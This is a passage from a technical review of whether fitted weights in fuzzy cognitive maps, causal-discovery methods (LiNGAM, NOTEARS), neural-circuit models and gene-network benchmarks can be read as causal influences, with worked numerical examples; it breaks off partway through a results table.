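Osoba and Kosko defend the maps as causal models that can represent loops of influence, which often occur in social systems. The usual graphs for causal inference cannot, because they are *acyclic*, meaning that no route along the arrows leads back to its start. Acyclic graphs are also hard to merge. If one expert draws an arrow from A to B and another draws one from B to A, the combined graph has a loop, whereas the average of two fuzzy cognitive maps is always another fuzzy cognitive map. Osoba and Kosko accept that the maps predict patterns, like the dolphins' cycle, instead of precise probabilities, and that it is hard to work backwards in them from an outcome to its causes.

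These are good reasons to allow loops, but they don't show that a fitted weight inside a loop is causal. Haavelmo's equations for the economy also had a loop, and regression could give the wrong sign for one of their coefficients. Fuzzy cognitive maps also differ less from acyclic graphs than they seem to. The update rule computes each step from the one before, so if we draw a map with a separate node for every concept at every step, the loops disappear.

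Osoba and Kosko write that "causality is what a fuzzy signed directed edge measures". *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2026) still defines a weight as the degree to which one concept causes another, and *Agentic Chunking and Bayesian De-chunking of AI Generated Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2026) applies the same definition to maps that AI systems generate. By this definition, the −0.5 in the dose map is as causal as the +0.5. An expert can use the definition to choose a weight, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a fitted weight is causal.

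By contrast, Nápoles, Grau and colleagues (2025) say in *Learning of Fuzzy Cognitive Map models without training data* that weights encode causal relationships in the traditional formalism, but that modern versions often replace these with correlation or association. Association is enough for forecasting and classification, which now account for much of the field. But mixing causal and associational language causes problems. For example, the same review that equates a classifier's weights with regression coefficients also says that the maps' "weighted causal relations" describe how changes in one concept influence others.

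### Levels, changes and the choice of f

Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2024), in *A revised cognitive mapping methodology for modeling and simulation*, raise a problem that affects even weights set by an expert. People read a positive weight as "when A increases, B increases", which describes changes, but the update rule computes B's next level from A's current level.

For example, suppose A is B's only cause, with a weight of +0.5, and let f be the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. A rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while B is at 0.9. The next value of B is tanh(0.5 × 0.6) = 0.29, so B falls even though A rose and the weight is positive, which contradicts the usual reading. A causal coefficient, however, compares two settings of A at the same moment. The sign is right for that comparison, because if A had stayed at 0.4, B would have fallen further, to tanh(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.20.

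Nápoles and colleagues propose running the map on changes instead of levels, with a separate equation that adds up the changes. Their rule also divides each concept's input by the total size of its incoming weights, to stop values from piling up at the ends of the scale. The rule makes the signs match the usual reading but changes what the sizes mean. If a concept has only one incoming arrow, the size of the weight cancels out, and the concept responds the same way whether the weight is 0.1 or 1.

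Their best-known illustration uses a small food chain of predators, prey and grass to examine the choice of f. They start all three concepts at 0.5 and run the same weights with two different functions. With the sigmoid, the map settles into the same final state from any starting values. With tanh, the three populations rise and fall in cycles. Nápoles and colleagues conclude that the same weights with two different functions make two different models. Because both functions are increasing, the weights still have the right sign for a single step with the other concepts held fixed. But the long-run effect on the grass of adding predators depends on f as well as on the weights.

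The sigmoid behaves this way in other maps too. For the 2026 review, the researchers generated 10,000 random maps of 2 to 20 concepts and started each from 100 random states. With the sigmoid at its default slope, every map ended in a single final state regardless of where it started. They concluded that such maps are useless for what-if questions.

A user can ask a "what if" question of a fuzzy cognitive map by changing a concept's starting value or by clamping the concept, which holds its value fixed at every step. Only clamping corresponds to setting a cause and keeping it there, because the effect of a starting value soon disappears. Suppose A has no incoming arrows and a weight of +0.8 to B. Whether A starts at 0 or 1, the sigmoid f returns it to f(0) = 0.5 after one step, and B ends at f(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.60. If we clamp A instead, B ends at 0.50 when A is 0 and at 0.69 when A is 1.

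### What could restore the causal reading

A map's regression coefficients can equal causal ones if the map includes every common cause of the concepts it links and its steps match the pace of the real process. Researchers have tried several ways to get closer to that result.

One option is to let experts constrain the signs of the weights. In the 2025 method of Nápoles and colleagues, experts give a range for each concept and can also require a weight to be positive, negative or zero. The computer then finds weights that keep the concepts within those ranges, without any training data. The signs are causal to the extent that the experts are right, but the sizes only reflect the target ranges. Constraints can also hide a bad fit without fixing it. If an expert insists that the drug's weight can't be negative, least squares on dose alone sets it to exactly 0, and a useful drug appears to do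 nothing.

Tyrovolas, Liang and Stylios (2023) instead restrict which arrows may receive weights. They accept that learned maps pick up spurious correlations, and use a measure called Liang–Kleeman information flow to decide from the data which concepts influence which. Only those arrows are allowed. The 2026 review notes that the study used a single dataset, on detecting faults in industrial equipment. Accurate fault detection is evidence of good prediction, but it can't confirm that the arrows are causal.

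Panda and Kosko deal with missing causes by adding a "phantom" concept to each expert's map and tuning its weights until the map reproduces the known cycle of the real system. A mixture of several such maps came closer to the real cycle than the individual maps did. This method may point experts to a cause they overlooked, but matching a cycle is again a kind of fitting.

A what-if test would be more direct, because it compares the map's prediction under clamping with the result of a real intervention. Wozniak and colleagues hope that others will use their virtual people to test new health programmes, which requires causal weights. Their method scores each map on how closely it follows one person's survey answers, so a good score doesn't show whether the map would respond to a new programme as that person would.

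The dose map shows how such a test would work. An experimenter would take patients whose illness is 0.6 and assign half of them a dose of 0.4 and the other half a dose of 0.8. Recovery would be 0.40 at the lower dose and 0.45 at the higher one. The map without illness predicts 0.45 at the lower dose and 0.40 at the higher one, so it fails the test.

Refitting the map to the trial's results would not be enough to correct it. Niskanen's regression has no constant term, so the weight on dose also includes the effect of illness, which the map leaves out. The weight comes out at −0.4 even though the doses were assigned at random. With a constant term, the same results give a weight of +0.5.

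## Whether data alone can fix the direction of influence

Researchers often have no causal graph, only a table of measurements, and hope to work out from the table which variables influence which. Take two normally distributed variables X and Y, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.6. Either of these equations could have produced the data:

Y = 0.6X + noise (X causes Y)
X = 0.6Y + noise (Y causes X)

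If X and Y are standardised, jointly Gaussian variables with correlation 0.6, each can be modelled as 0.6 times the other plus independent noise of variance 0.64 (because 0.6² + 0.64 = 1). The two models have the same prediction error and the same joint distribution, so no sample, however large, favours either. Yet setting X one unit higher raises Y by 0.6 if X causes Y, and leaves Y unchanged if Y causes X. Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006) point out in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* that a method based only on covariances cannot distinguish the two directions.

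### Markov equivalence

A third variable sometimes helps. Let W also have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that the arrow between X and Y has weight 0.6 and the arrow between Y and W has weight 0.5. The arrows can point in four ways:

| Graph | Correlation of X and W | Effect on Y of raising X by 1 | Effect on W of raising X by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X → Y → W (chain) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
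| X ← Y ← W (chain) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| X ← Y → W (fork) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| X → Y ← W (collider) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

In the chains and the fork, X and W are correlated only because of Y, so they are independent among cases with the same Y (conditional independence given Y). In the collider, X and W are unrelated overall but become related among cases with the same Y. Data can therefore distinguish the collider from the chains and the fork, but not the chains and the fork from one another. If the collider is right, the weight of 0.6 from X to Y is causal.

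Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are called *Markov equivalent*. Two acyclic graphs are equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not linked (Ni, 2026, *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*).

By this test, measuring more variables may not help. In the dose example, every pair among illness, dose and recovery is linked, so no collider counts and all six orderings of the three variables are equivalent. Even when illness is measured, the total effect of the dose on recovery could be +1 (if illness comes first, then dose), −0.5 (if the dose comes first) or 0 (if recovery comes before the dose). Adjusting for illness gave the right answer earlier only because we had assumed the graph.

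The PC algorithm, the classic search method, starts by linking every pair of variables. It removes a link whenever the two variables are independent, or independent given some of the others. It then marks the colliders, adds any arrows that follow from them, and leaves the remaining links without a direction. The algorithm requires that there are no hidden common causes. It also requires *faithfulness*, meaning that no independence in the data results from effects that happen to cancel.

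A failure of faithfulness can reverse an inferred arrow. The drug in the earlier example lowers blood pressure by 2 units directly and raises it by 1 unit for each kilo of weight gain. If the drug adds 2 kilos instead of 3, the effects cancel, so the drug and blood pressure are uncorrelated, while both remain correlated with body weight. The PC algorithm then removes the link between drug and blood pressure and marks body weight as a collider, so its output wrongly shows blood pressure causing weight gain. In a finite sample, effects that nearly cancel can cause the same mistake.

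### How non-Gaussian noise breaks the tie

With two variables, the tie between the two directions of influence depends on the normal (Gaussian) distribution, which variances and covariances describe completely. Other distributions contain more information, and Shimizu and colleagues showed that it can determine the whole graph in a model they called LiNGAM (for "linear, non-Gaussian, acyclic model").

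An example with coin tosses shows how. Let X be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let the noise E be +0.8 or −0.8, independently of X, and let Y = 0.6X + E. (LiNGAM assumes continuous noise, but two-valued noise makes the arithmetic easier to follow.) The variances are still 1 and the correlation is still 0.6, so least squares gives a weight of 0.6 in both directions. There are four equally likely cases:

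| X | Y | Residual of Y given X: Y − 0.6X | Residual of X given Y: X − 0.6Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 1.4 | +0.8 | 0.16 |
| +1 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 1.12 |
| −1 | 0.2 | +0.8 | −1.12 |
| −1 | −1.4 | −0.8 | −0.16 |

In the causal direction, the residual is the noise E. It is +0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability whatever X is, so it is independent of X. In the reverse direction, the residual has zero correlation with Y, as least squares guarantees, but it still depends on Y. Its size is 0.16 when Y is far from zero and 1.12 when Y is close to it. Someone who regressed each variable on the other and looked for this kind of dependence would conclude that X causes Y.

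The argument works for any linear pair. Write Y = bX + E, and let a be the least-squares weight in the reverse direction. The reverse residual is

X − aY = (1 − ab)X − aE

Both Y and the reverse residual contain X and E. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two sums of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. So if either X or E is not Gaussian, the reverse residual must depend on Y.

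For larger graphs, Shimizu and colleagues used *independent component analysis*, a method that separates mixtures of independent non-Gaussian signals. It recovers formulas for the noise terms, but not which variable each belongs to. In the example, the formulas are X and Y − 0.6X. The first doesn't contain Y, so it can't be Y's noise and must be X's. The second must then be Y's noise, and it gives the causal weight of 0.6. An acyclic graph always allows exactly one such matching.

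A later version, *DirectLiNGAM* (2011), instead looks for a variable that is independent of the residuals from regressing each of the others on it. It places that variable first in the causal order, subtracts its contribution from the rest and repeats. Once the order is complete, it regresses each variable on the ones before it. The final weights are still ordinary regression coefficients, but they are also causal influences if the method's assumptions hold, because each variable has then been regressed on the right inputs.

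### What LiNGAM assumes

LiNGAM assumes that every relationship is linear, that no variable influences itself through a loop, and that the noise terms are non-Gaussian and independent of one another. The independence assumption is usually the hardest to defend. It rules out hidden confounders, since an unrecorded common cause of two variables would be part of both their noise terms.

When the dose records omit illness and the noise is no longer Gaussian, the residual depends on the input in both directions of regression. The dose is X = Z + U and recovery is Y = X − 3Z + E, where Z is illness. Regressing Y on X leaves the residual −1.5Z + 1.5U + E, which shares Z and U with the dose. Regressing X on Y leaves (4Z + 7U + E)/6, which shares all three terms with recovery. *Estimation of causal orders in a linear non-Gaussian acyclic model* (2012) relies on the general result that a hidden confounder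 makes the input and the residual dependent.

An analyst could take dependence in both directions as a warning that the model is missing something. But DirectLiNGAM returns a causal order anyway, because it places first whichever variable has the least dependent residuals. The original LiNGAM group soon turned to hidden variables. In *Estimation of linear, non-gaussian causal models*, Hoyer, Shimizu and Kerminen (2006) note that their earlier result on recovering the full model applied only when there were no hidden variables.

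Ni adds that measurement errors cause similar trouble, and that nearly Gaussian noise gives little information about direction in a finite sample. Shimizu and colleagues suggest tests that can expose some violated assumptions, but they write that observational data can never fully confirm the assumptions and that only controlled experiments can verify a causal model.

Curved relationships can also reveal the direction of influence. If Y is a non-linear function of X plus noise independent of X, then X usually cannot be written as a function of Y plus noise independent of Y. This may establish the direction, but no single causal weight describes a curved relationship.

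### NOTEARS

Searching for the best graph is slow because the number of acyclic graphs grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaced this search with the kind of gradient-based optimisation that people use to train neural networks. (A DAG is a directed acyclic graph.) Their method, NOTEARS, predicts every variable from all the others and adjusts the whole table of weights W at once to reduce the total squared error. The difficulty is to keep the arrows from forming loops, and for this they found a smooth function that measures how far W is from being acyclic:

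h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d

Here d is the number of variables and W∘W is the table of squared weights. The matrix exponential, exp, combines routes of every length through the graph, and the trace, tr, picks out the routes that return to their starting point. Because the weights are squared, positive and negative loops cannot cancel. With only two variables A and B, the function is

h = 2 cosh(w_AB × w_BA) − 2

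The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, is 1 at zero and larger everywhere else, so h is zero only if at least one of the two weights is zero. NOTEARS increases the penalty on h until the loops have practically vanished and then sets every weight smaller than 0.3 in magnitude to zero.

Zheng and colleagues tested NOTEARS on data from random graphs of 10 to 100 variables, with weights of random sign and magnitude between 0.5 and 2. It recovered the graphs well, and on graphs with many arrows it clearly beat a leading search method. It did much worse on real measurements of 11 proteins and other molecules in human immune cells. The network biologists accept for these molecules has 20 arrows. NOTEARS drew 16, and correcting its graph would take 22 additions, deletions or reversals, two more than a graph with no arrows would need.

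### Why the simulated graphs were easy

Squared error should not distinguish the two directions in general, so the good results on simulated data need an explanation. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) traced these results to the variances of the variables. They proved that, with two variables, least squares always selects the arrow from the lower-variance variable to the higher-variance one.

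Suppose that A has variance 1 and B = 2A + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. The error of a graph is the sum of the errors in predicting each variable from its direct causes, and a variable without causes contributes its whole variance:

| Scale | Variance of A | Variance of B | Error of A → B | Error of B → A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1 | 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 5 + 0.2 = 5.2 |
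| A in decimetres instead of metres | 100 | 5 | 100 + 1 = 101 | 5 + 20 = 25 |
| Both standardised to variance 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 |

On the original scale, least squares finds the true direction. Measuring A in decimetres reverses the answer, and standardising the variables restores the tie.

In simulated data, variance tends to grow along the causal order, because each variable adds its own noise to what it gets from its causes. Reisach and colleagues defined *varsortability* as the share of directed paths that end at a variable with higher variance than the one they start from. It averaged above 0.94 in simulations like those used to test NOTEARS. They also built a deliberately crude method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those with lower variance, and it performed as well as NOTEARS on the raw data.

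On standardised data, the performance of NOTEARS went from excellent to far worse. It no longer recovered even the Markov equivalence class, which it is possible to find without any information about scale. A simpler test on simulated chains of ten variables shows how much the scale had given away. Sorting by variance found the direction of the chain in 99.4% of cases on raw data and 50.0% on standardised data, which is no better than tossing a coin. (With weaker weights, between 0.1 and 0.9 in magnitude, it was right in only 62.6% of cases even on raw data.)

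Standardising does not make these benchmarks fair either. In a chain where every weight and every noise variance is 1, the correlations between neighbours rise in the causal direction, from 0.71 to 0.82 to 0.87 and so on. A rule based on this pattern found the direction of 97.0% of the standardised ten-variable chains. The pattern comes from how researchers draw their random weights and noise, and I see no reason to expect it in a cell or an economy. In the protein data, varsortability was 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Most of the methods that Reisach and colleagues tried on those data did about as well as regression in a random order.

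Variance can still be legitimate evidence about direction. Ni cites a 2014 proof that a linear Gaussian graph is identifiable if all the noise terms have equal variance. Dallakyan and Ni relaxed this kind of condition in 2025, with a method that compares the noise variances along a candidate order as a group instead of one at a time. But an assumption about variances can be true in one set of units and false in another, so Ni warns that standardising is a modelling choice rather than a harmless preparatory step. Measuring both variables in the same unit doesn't guarantee that their variances indicate the direction. In an example from Reisach and colleagues, a darts player's distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the effect may well vary less than the cause.

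DirectLiNGAM avoids this problem because changing units does not affect whether a residual is independent of an input. *AdaPS-LiNGAM* (2026) adapts the approach to small samples.

### Why a more flexible network does not help

A neural network can represent almost any relationship, so without such assumptions both directions can again fit the data equally well. In the coin-toss example, X is +1 whenever Y is 1.4 or −0.2, and −1 whenever Y is 0.2 or −1.4, so X is an exact function of Y. A network could easily learn this function and reproduce the data perfectly with an arrow from Y to X. In that model, setting X has no effect on Y. LiNGAM excludes the model only because the function isn't a straight line.

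This is one case of the theorem by Xia and colleagues discussed earlier. For almost every data-generating system, a causal model built from neural networks can match the observational data perfectly and still be wrong about interventions. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a system drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one. The theorem doesn't contradict LiNGAM, because it concerns all possible systems, while LiNGAM is restricted to linear ones with independent non-Gaussian noise.

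Xia and colleagues supply the missing information as a causal graph. Their *neural causal model* has a separate network for each variable. Each network's inputs are the variable's direct causes in the graph and random numbers that stand for everything unrecorded. Two variables can share a random number only if the graph allows them a hidden common cause. To predict the effect of an intervention on X, the user replaces X's network with a constant and runs the rest.

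Even with the graph, the data may not determine an effect. Xia and colleagues test for this by training two copies of the model on the same data, pushing one towards the smallest effect that fits and the other towards the largest. If both copies end up with the same effect, it is identifiable.

Suppose that X and Y are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and agree in 80% of cases. If the graph has an arrow from X to Y and no hidden common cause, the data determine the effect of X on Y. Setting X to 1 instead of 0 raises the probability that Y = 1 from 0.2 to 0.8, an effect of +0.6. If the graph also allows a hidden common cause, the data do not determine what Y would have been in the cases where X had its other value. Depending on those missing outcomes, the effect could be anywhere from −0.2 to +0.8, so even its sign is unknown, although the graph specifies the direction of the arrow.

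In experiments on eight small graphs, the gap between the two copies shrank towards zero for the four graphs with an identifiable effect and stayed large for the other four. Xia and colleagues also trained an ordinary generative model on the identifiable graphs and used the observed association as their estimate of the effect of an intervention. The model fit the data better as the sample grew, but the estimate was correct on only one graph, where the association and the effect are equal.

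The guarantee covers the effect the whole model computes, not the weights inside it. A neural causal model can correctly predict the effect of an intervention even if its networks do not match the real mechanisms.

Sometimes background knowledge supplies the direction of influence. Young, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Causal Structures with a Redundant Input Neural Network*, study how mutations in cancer cells alter the activity of genes. Biologists already know that the mutations are the causes, so the network has mutations as inputs and gene activity as outputs. Its hidden units stand for the unmeasured signalling proteins in between, and every mutation connects directly to every hidden layer. Young and colleagues read the non-zero weights as causal arrows. Ordinary training would leave nearly every weight non-zero, so they add a penalty that pushes weights towards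 zero. Knowing that mutations come first does not establish that the arrows among the hidden units are right. To check those arrows, Young and colleagues simulated data from a network they had designed, because no accurate and complete map of a real cell's signalling was available.

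## How fitted weights compare with known connections

Real data rarely satisfy the assumptions exactly, so how far researchers can trust a fitted weight is partly an empirical question. Answering it requires a system whose connections they already know. Neuroscientists usually simulate a network with weights they choose (the *teacher*), fit a second network (the *student*) to the teacher's activity, and compare the two. Geneticists can check their models against living cells by suppressing one gene and measuring how the others respond.

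### False connections with every neuron recorded

Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, found that sophisticated inference methods reported connections that did not exist, even with unlimited recordings of every neuron. Such recordings have no sampling error and leave out no neurons that could be confounders. The false connections linked neurons with highly correlated activity. They arose when the statistical model differed from the network's true dynamics, a mismatch that Das and Fiete consider inevitable with real brains.

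If neuron A drives both B and C, adjusting for A should bring B's weight in a regression for C to zero, but only if the model has the right form for A's influence. Suppose that A is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that B and C each equal max(0, A) plus private noise of variance v. A straight line in A cannot follow the bend at zero, so least squares uses B to make up the difference and gives it a weight of

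1 / (1 + 18v)

Reducing v from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the correlation between B and C from 0.31 to 0.82 and the false weight from 0.10 to 0.53. More data would not change the false weight in either case, but replacing the input A with max(0, A) would bring it to zero in both.

Strongly recurrent networks, in which activity keeps circulating through loops, have many correlations between unconnected neurons. For example, three neurons A, B and C could sit in a row, with neighbours exciting each other. At each step, a neuron's activity is 0.6 times the sum of its neighbours' previous activity, plus its own independent noise. A and C have no connection, yet their correlation settles at 0.56. With weights of 0.3, it would be only 0.10.

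Das and Fiete suggest pushing the circuit far from equilibrium with a simple suppressive input and inferring the connections from what follows. This can help because, shortly after the suppression, activity has not had time to travel along many indirect routes. In the three-neuron row, if the input silences all three neurons, their activity one step later is only private noise, and A and C are uncorrelated. After another step the correlation is 0.26, and it then climbs back towards 0.56. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* adds the practical advantage that experimenters need not stimulate and track many neurons individually. The claim is only that this kind of sampling could reduce the bias.

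### Neurons that nobody recorded

Most recordings cover a tiny fraction of a circuit. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects the apparent mechanism. The study simulated two circuits that both keep a running total of a sensory signal. A single neuron's activity fades within a short time constant τ, so the memory has to come from the connections. In a *line attractor*, one pattern of activity excites itself just enough to offset its decay. In a *feedforward chain*, each pattern passes the signal to the next, and none excites itself.

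Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables to each recording. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well. To identify the mechanism, the researchers used a score from earlier work, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the model's longest and second-longest time constants. Neuroscientists had taken a score above 1 as a sign of an approximate line attractor. Both models scored above 6, meaning the longest time constant was more than 64 times the second-longest. The score therefore correctly identified the line attractor, but it also misidentified the chain as one, even though the chain had no such long time constant.

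This happens because a chain's memory lasts only about τ times the number of neurons in it, so a model with few units can reproduce a long memory only through self-excitation. For example, suppose a hidden neuron H drives a recorded neuron R with a weight of 2, neither excites itself, and both receive independent noise. Because H's input lingers, R's activity lasts longer than it would alone. For a very long recording of R, the formula that Qian and colleagues derive gives R a weight of +2/3 to itself, instead of the true weight of 0, and a time constant of τ/(1 − 2/3) = 3τ. If H inhibited R with a weight of −2, the fitted weight would still be +2/3. If the recording included both neurons, the formula would return all the true weights.

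When the teacher's weights were symmetric (the same from neuron i to neuron j as from j to i), recording only 5% of the neurons was enough to tell whether the circuit was a line attractor, and the student showed no spurious one. But brain circuits are not necessarily symmetric. For some nonlinear teachers with asymmetric weights, the student had stable states or cycles that the teacher lacked. Several recent papers have proposed line attractors in the brain based on models fitted in this way, and Qian and colleagues recommend testing such proposals by perturbing the neurons directly.

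### Shared input mistaken for coupling

*Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* (Sachdeva, Bak and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding a hidden variable to represent the unrecorded neurons is not enough to correct for their influence. The paper's model explains a neuron's activity by its *coupling* to other recorded neurons, its *tuning* to the stimulus, a hidden input shared with the other neurons, and private noise.

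In a simple example, two unconnected neurons each respond with a weight of 1 to both the stimulus and a shared hidden input, and each has private noise. All the sources are independent with variance 1. Regressing one neuron on the other and the stimulus gives a coupling of 0.5 and a tuning of 0.5, although the true values are 0 and 1. Adding the hidden input to the model allows it to represent the true values, but the wrong ones still fit equally well, so the coupling is not identifiable.

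Even when many solutions fit equally well, repeated fits can agree on the same wrong one, so their agreement is no evidence that the weights are right. Sachdeva and colleagues started the fitting from 30 different points and got nearly the same wrong answer every time, with coupling too high and tuning too low. The solutions clustered where the model attributed as much of the neuron's variability as possible to private noise. In the two-neuron example, this point is the coupling of 0.5 that ordinary regression gives.

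Knowing which weights are zero solved the problem. In the example, if we know that the neurons are unconnected, only the true solution remains. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the general case requires at least as many known zeros among the coupling and tuning weights as there are hidden inputs, along with a technical condition. They then simulated 25 combinations of average coupling and tuning. When they gave the fitting procedure the true list of non-zero weights, the errors shrank by an order of magnitude, to practically nothing. A list estimated from the data worked less well but was still a clear improvement. Accurate fits required both a list and a hidden input in the model. Without a list, the model with a hidden input did about as badly as the model without one, and the list hardly helped a model that had no hidden input.

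Sachdeva and colleagues also applied the method to recordings from monkey visual cortex and rat auditory cortex. It gave stronger tuning and larger coupling weights overall than the standard regression, whereas the simulations had suggested stronger tuning but smaller coupling weights. The researchers think the mismatch may be because real neurons have both positive and negative correlations, while the simulations had only positive ones. Nobody knows the true weights in these animals, so we cannot tell from the recordings which estimates are closer to the truth.

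### What a wiring diagram adds

Neuroscientists can sometimes tell which weights are non-zero from a *connectome*, an anatomical map of which neurons connect to which. The map may not include the strength or sign of the connections. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tested the value of a connectome on a simulated zebrafish larva that swims in response to moving stripes. The larva's visual and movement circuit has 36 units with known weights.

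The researchers had a language model write programs to predict the units' activity, then improve them over hundreds of attempts. They ranked the programs by their prediction error on three patterns of motion and held back a fourth. On those three, the best program's error was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods, but its predictions were much worse on the fourth.

Lueckmann and colleagues then compared mechanisms by calculating how a small change in each unit's activity would affect every other unit at the next step. In the true circuit, a late group of visual units gets its input from an early group. The best program largely missed these connections and instead had connections among the late units, which the true circuit lacks.

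A second search used an outline of the circuit and a yes/no table of its connections, without strengths or signs. The best program from this search had the correct pattern of excitation and inhibition between the early and late groups, and the correct relative strengths. Its connectivity error was more than 30 times smaller than that of the first search's best program, and it predicted activity under the fourth pattern much better. The 50 best programs from each search differed in the same way.

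The conditions were favourable, since the data covered all 36 units with little noise and included the sensory input that drove them. When the researchers removed this input from the true circuit's equations, they predicted activity less accurately than a forecast of no change. Anyone who ranked models by prediction error on data without the sensory input would therefore have rejected the correct mechanism.

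Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, examined the harder case in which most neurons are not recorded. They gave each student network its teacher's connectome, and the student learned the properties of individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input, from the activity of a small sample of the teacher's neurons. Two of the teachers used fruit fly connectomes, one from the larva's movement circuit and one from the adult's circuit for sense of direction. The students predicted the unrecorded neurons well above chance. The sample size they needed depended on the number of independent patterns in the activity, and a larger network did not by itself require more recordings. Students without the connectome failed to predict the unrecorded neurons. This is strong evidence that activity alone leaves much of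 a circuit undetermined, but it doesn't show that anyone can infer wiring from activity, because the students were given the wiring.

### Correct states with the wrong dynamics

A fitted model can also contain the right hidden quantities and still be wrong about how they change. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (Zang, Hao and Cai, 2026) demonstrated this with the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for a squid nerve fibre. In these equations, the electric current depends on three gating variables that nobody could observe directly. Zang and colleagues simulated 2,600 recordings of current and voltage, trained models on them without the gating variables, and looked for those variables inside the models.

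They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. In simulated experiments where the experimenter controls the voltage, they could decode the fastest gating variable from the models' hidden variables and the voltage with an R² above 0.99. But when they used the models' own equations to calculate how quickly this variable was changing, R² averaged only 0.27, 0.30 and 0.11 for models with three, five and six hidden variables.

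The decoding score is less impressive than it looks, because the voltage alone predicts the variable with an R² of 0.976. Small errors also matter more for a variable that changes quickly. If its time constant is 0.1 milliseconds, an error of 0.01 in its value adds an error of 0.1 per millisecond to its rate of change. The test could still be passed, since R² for the rate of change was 0.995 or 0.970 when Zang and colleagues replaced the learned hidden variables with known transformations of the true ones.

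They also compared two versions of a method that learns equations from data, one with the experimenter's command as an input and one without it. Both recovered the gating variables about equally well on new types of experiment (R² of 0.74). In experiments with controlled voltage, however, the version with the command had an R² of 0.63 for how its hidden variables changed, while the version without it had −0.12, which is worse than guessing the average. A model's weights determine how its variables change, so being able to decode a quantity from a model is weak evidence that its weights are right.

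### Gene networks and real knock-downs

Simulated teachers may be easier or harder to recover than natural systems. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) instead uses experiments in which biologists knocked down individual genes, or reduced their activity, in two human cell lines. The data cover 622 knocked-down genes in K562 and 383 in RPE1, with more than 160,000 cells for each line. A method receives 80% of the cells and returns a list of arrows between genes.

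CausalBench tests the network on the remaining cells. For an arrow from gene A to gene B, it compares B's activity in cells where A was knocked down with B's activity in untreated cells. The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far one of these two distributions would have to move to match the other, and a higher average over the arrows means the method has found stronger effects. The *false omission rate* is the share of gene pairs left unlinked by the network in which knocking down one gene has a significant effect on the other. Neither score shows whether a weight has the right sign or whether an effect is direct or passes through other genes.

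Methods that used the knock-downs did no better than methods that used only untreated cells, contrary to theory and to results on simulated data. The top method for K562 was GRNBoost, which ranks genes by how well they predict one another and has no basis in causal theory. For RPE1, it was the deliberately crude method from Reisach and colleagues that sorts variables by variance. Computational limits may explain part of the failure. Most methods could not handle all the genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues divided the genes into groups, which made every gene outside a group a possible hidden confounder. *When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?* (2026) notes that correlation-based methods also matched or beat more advanced causal ones in a newer benchmark, geneRNIB.

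More recent methods do benefit from the knock-downs. *PSGRN* (Song, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that won a public CausalBench competition in 2023. The method labels correlated pairs of genes as linked, trains a classifier on these provisional labels and on average gene activity before and after knock-downs, and then uses the classifier's predictions to correct the labels. When it used only untreated cells, 70% of its top 1,000 pairs for K562 showed a significant effect in the held-out cells, compared with 99.5% when it used all the knock-down data.

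Much of this success comes from correlation. On a summary of the Wasserstein scores for K562, PSGRN scored 0.325, and choosing the 1,000 most correlated pairs scored 0.293. GRNBoost scored 0.122, and DCDI, a causal method that fits neural networks under a no-loops constraint, scored about 0.105.

It is less clear how much PSGRN misses. Song and colleagues report false omission rates for K562 of 0.82 with 1,000 pairs and 0.85 with 5,000. A longer list should omit fewer effects, so these figures may be one minus the rate, which is what their charts plot. A comparison with databases of known gene interactions is easier to interpret. The databases contained 67% of the 5,000 pairs, but these matches made up only 6% of the interactions listed there.

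A simple method, *Mean Difference*, slightly outperformed PSGRN on K562 in the knock-down tests. It draws arrows from a gene to the genes whose average activity differs most between cells with that gene knocked down and untreated cells. This gives it a large advantage on CausalBench, because the held-out cells come from the same knock-downs and the test measures the same effects again. Song and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, withholding all the cells for some knock-downs. Mean Difference cannot make predictions for those knock-downs, but PSGRN could, and its Wasserstein scores were on average more than twice those of GRNBoost.

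To find out why causal methods do badly on real cells, Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, first tried them on simulated genes with known arrows. Their score combines precision (the share of reported arrows that are real) with recall (the share of real arrows that the method reports), and gives more importance to precision. With 10 genes, a knock-down of every gene and no measurement noise, the averages were:

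| Method | How it chooses arrows | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AVICI | a neural network trained on simulated systems with known graphs | 0.92 |
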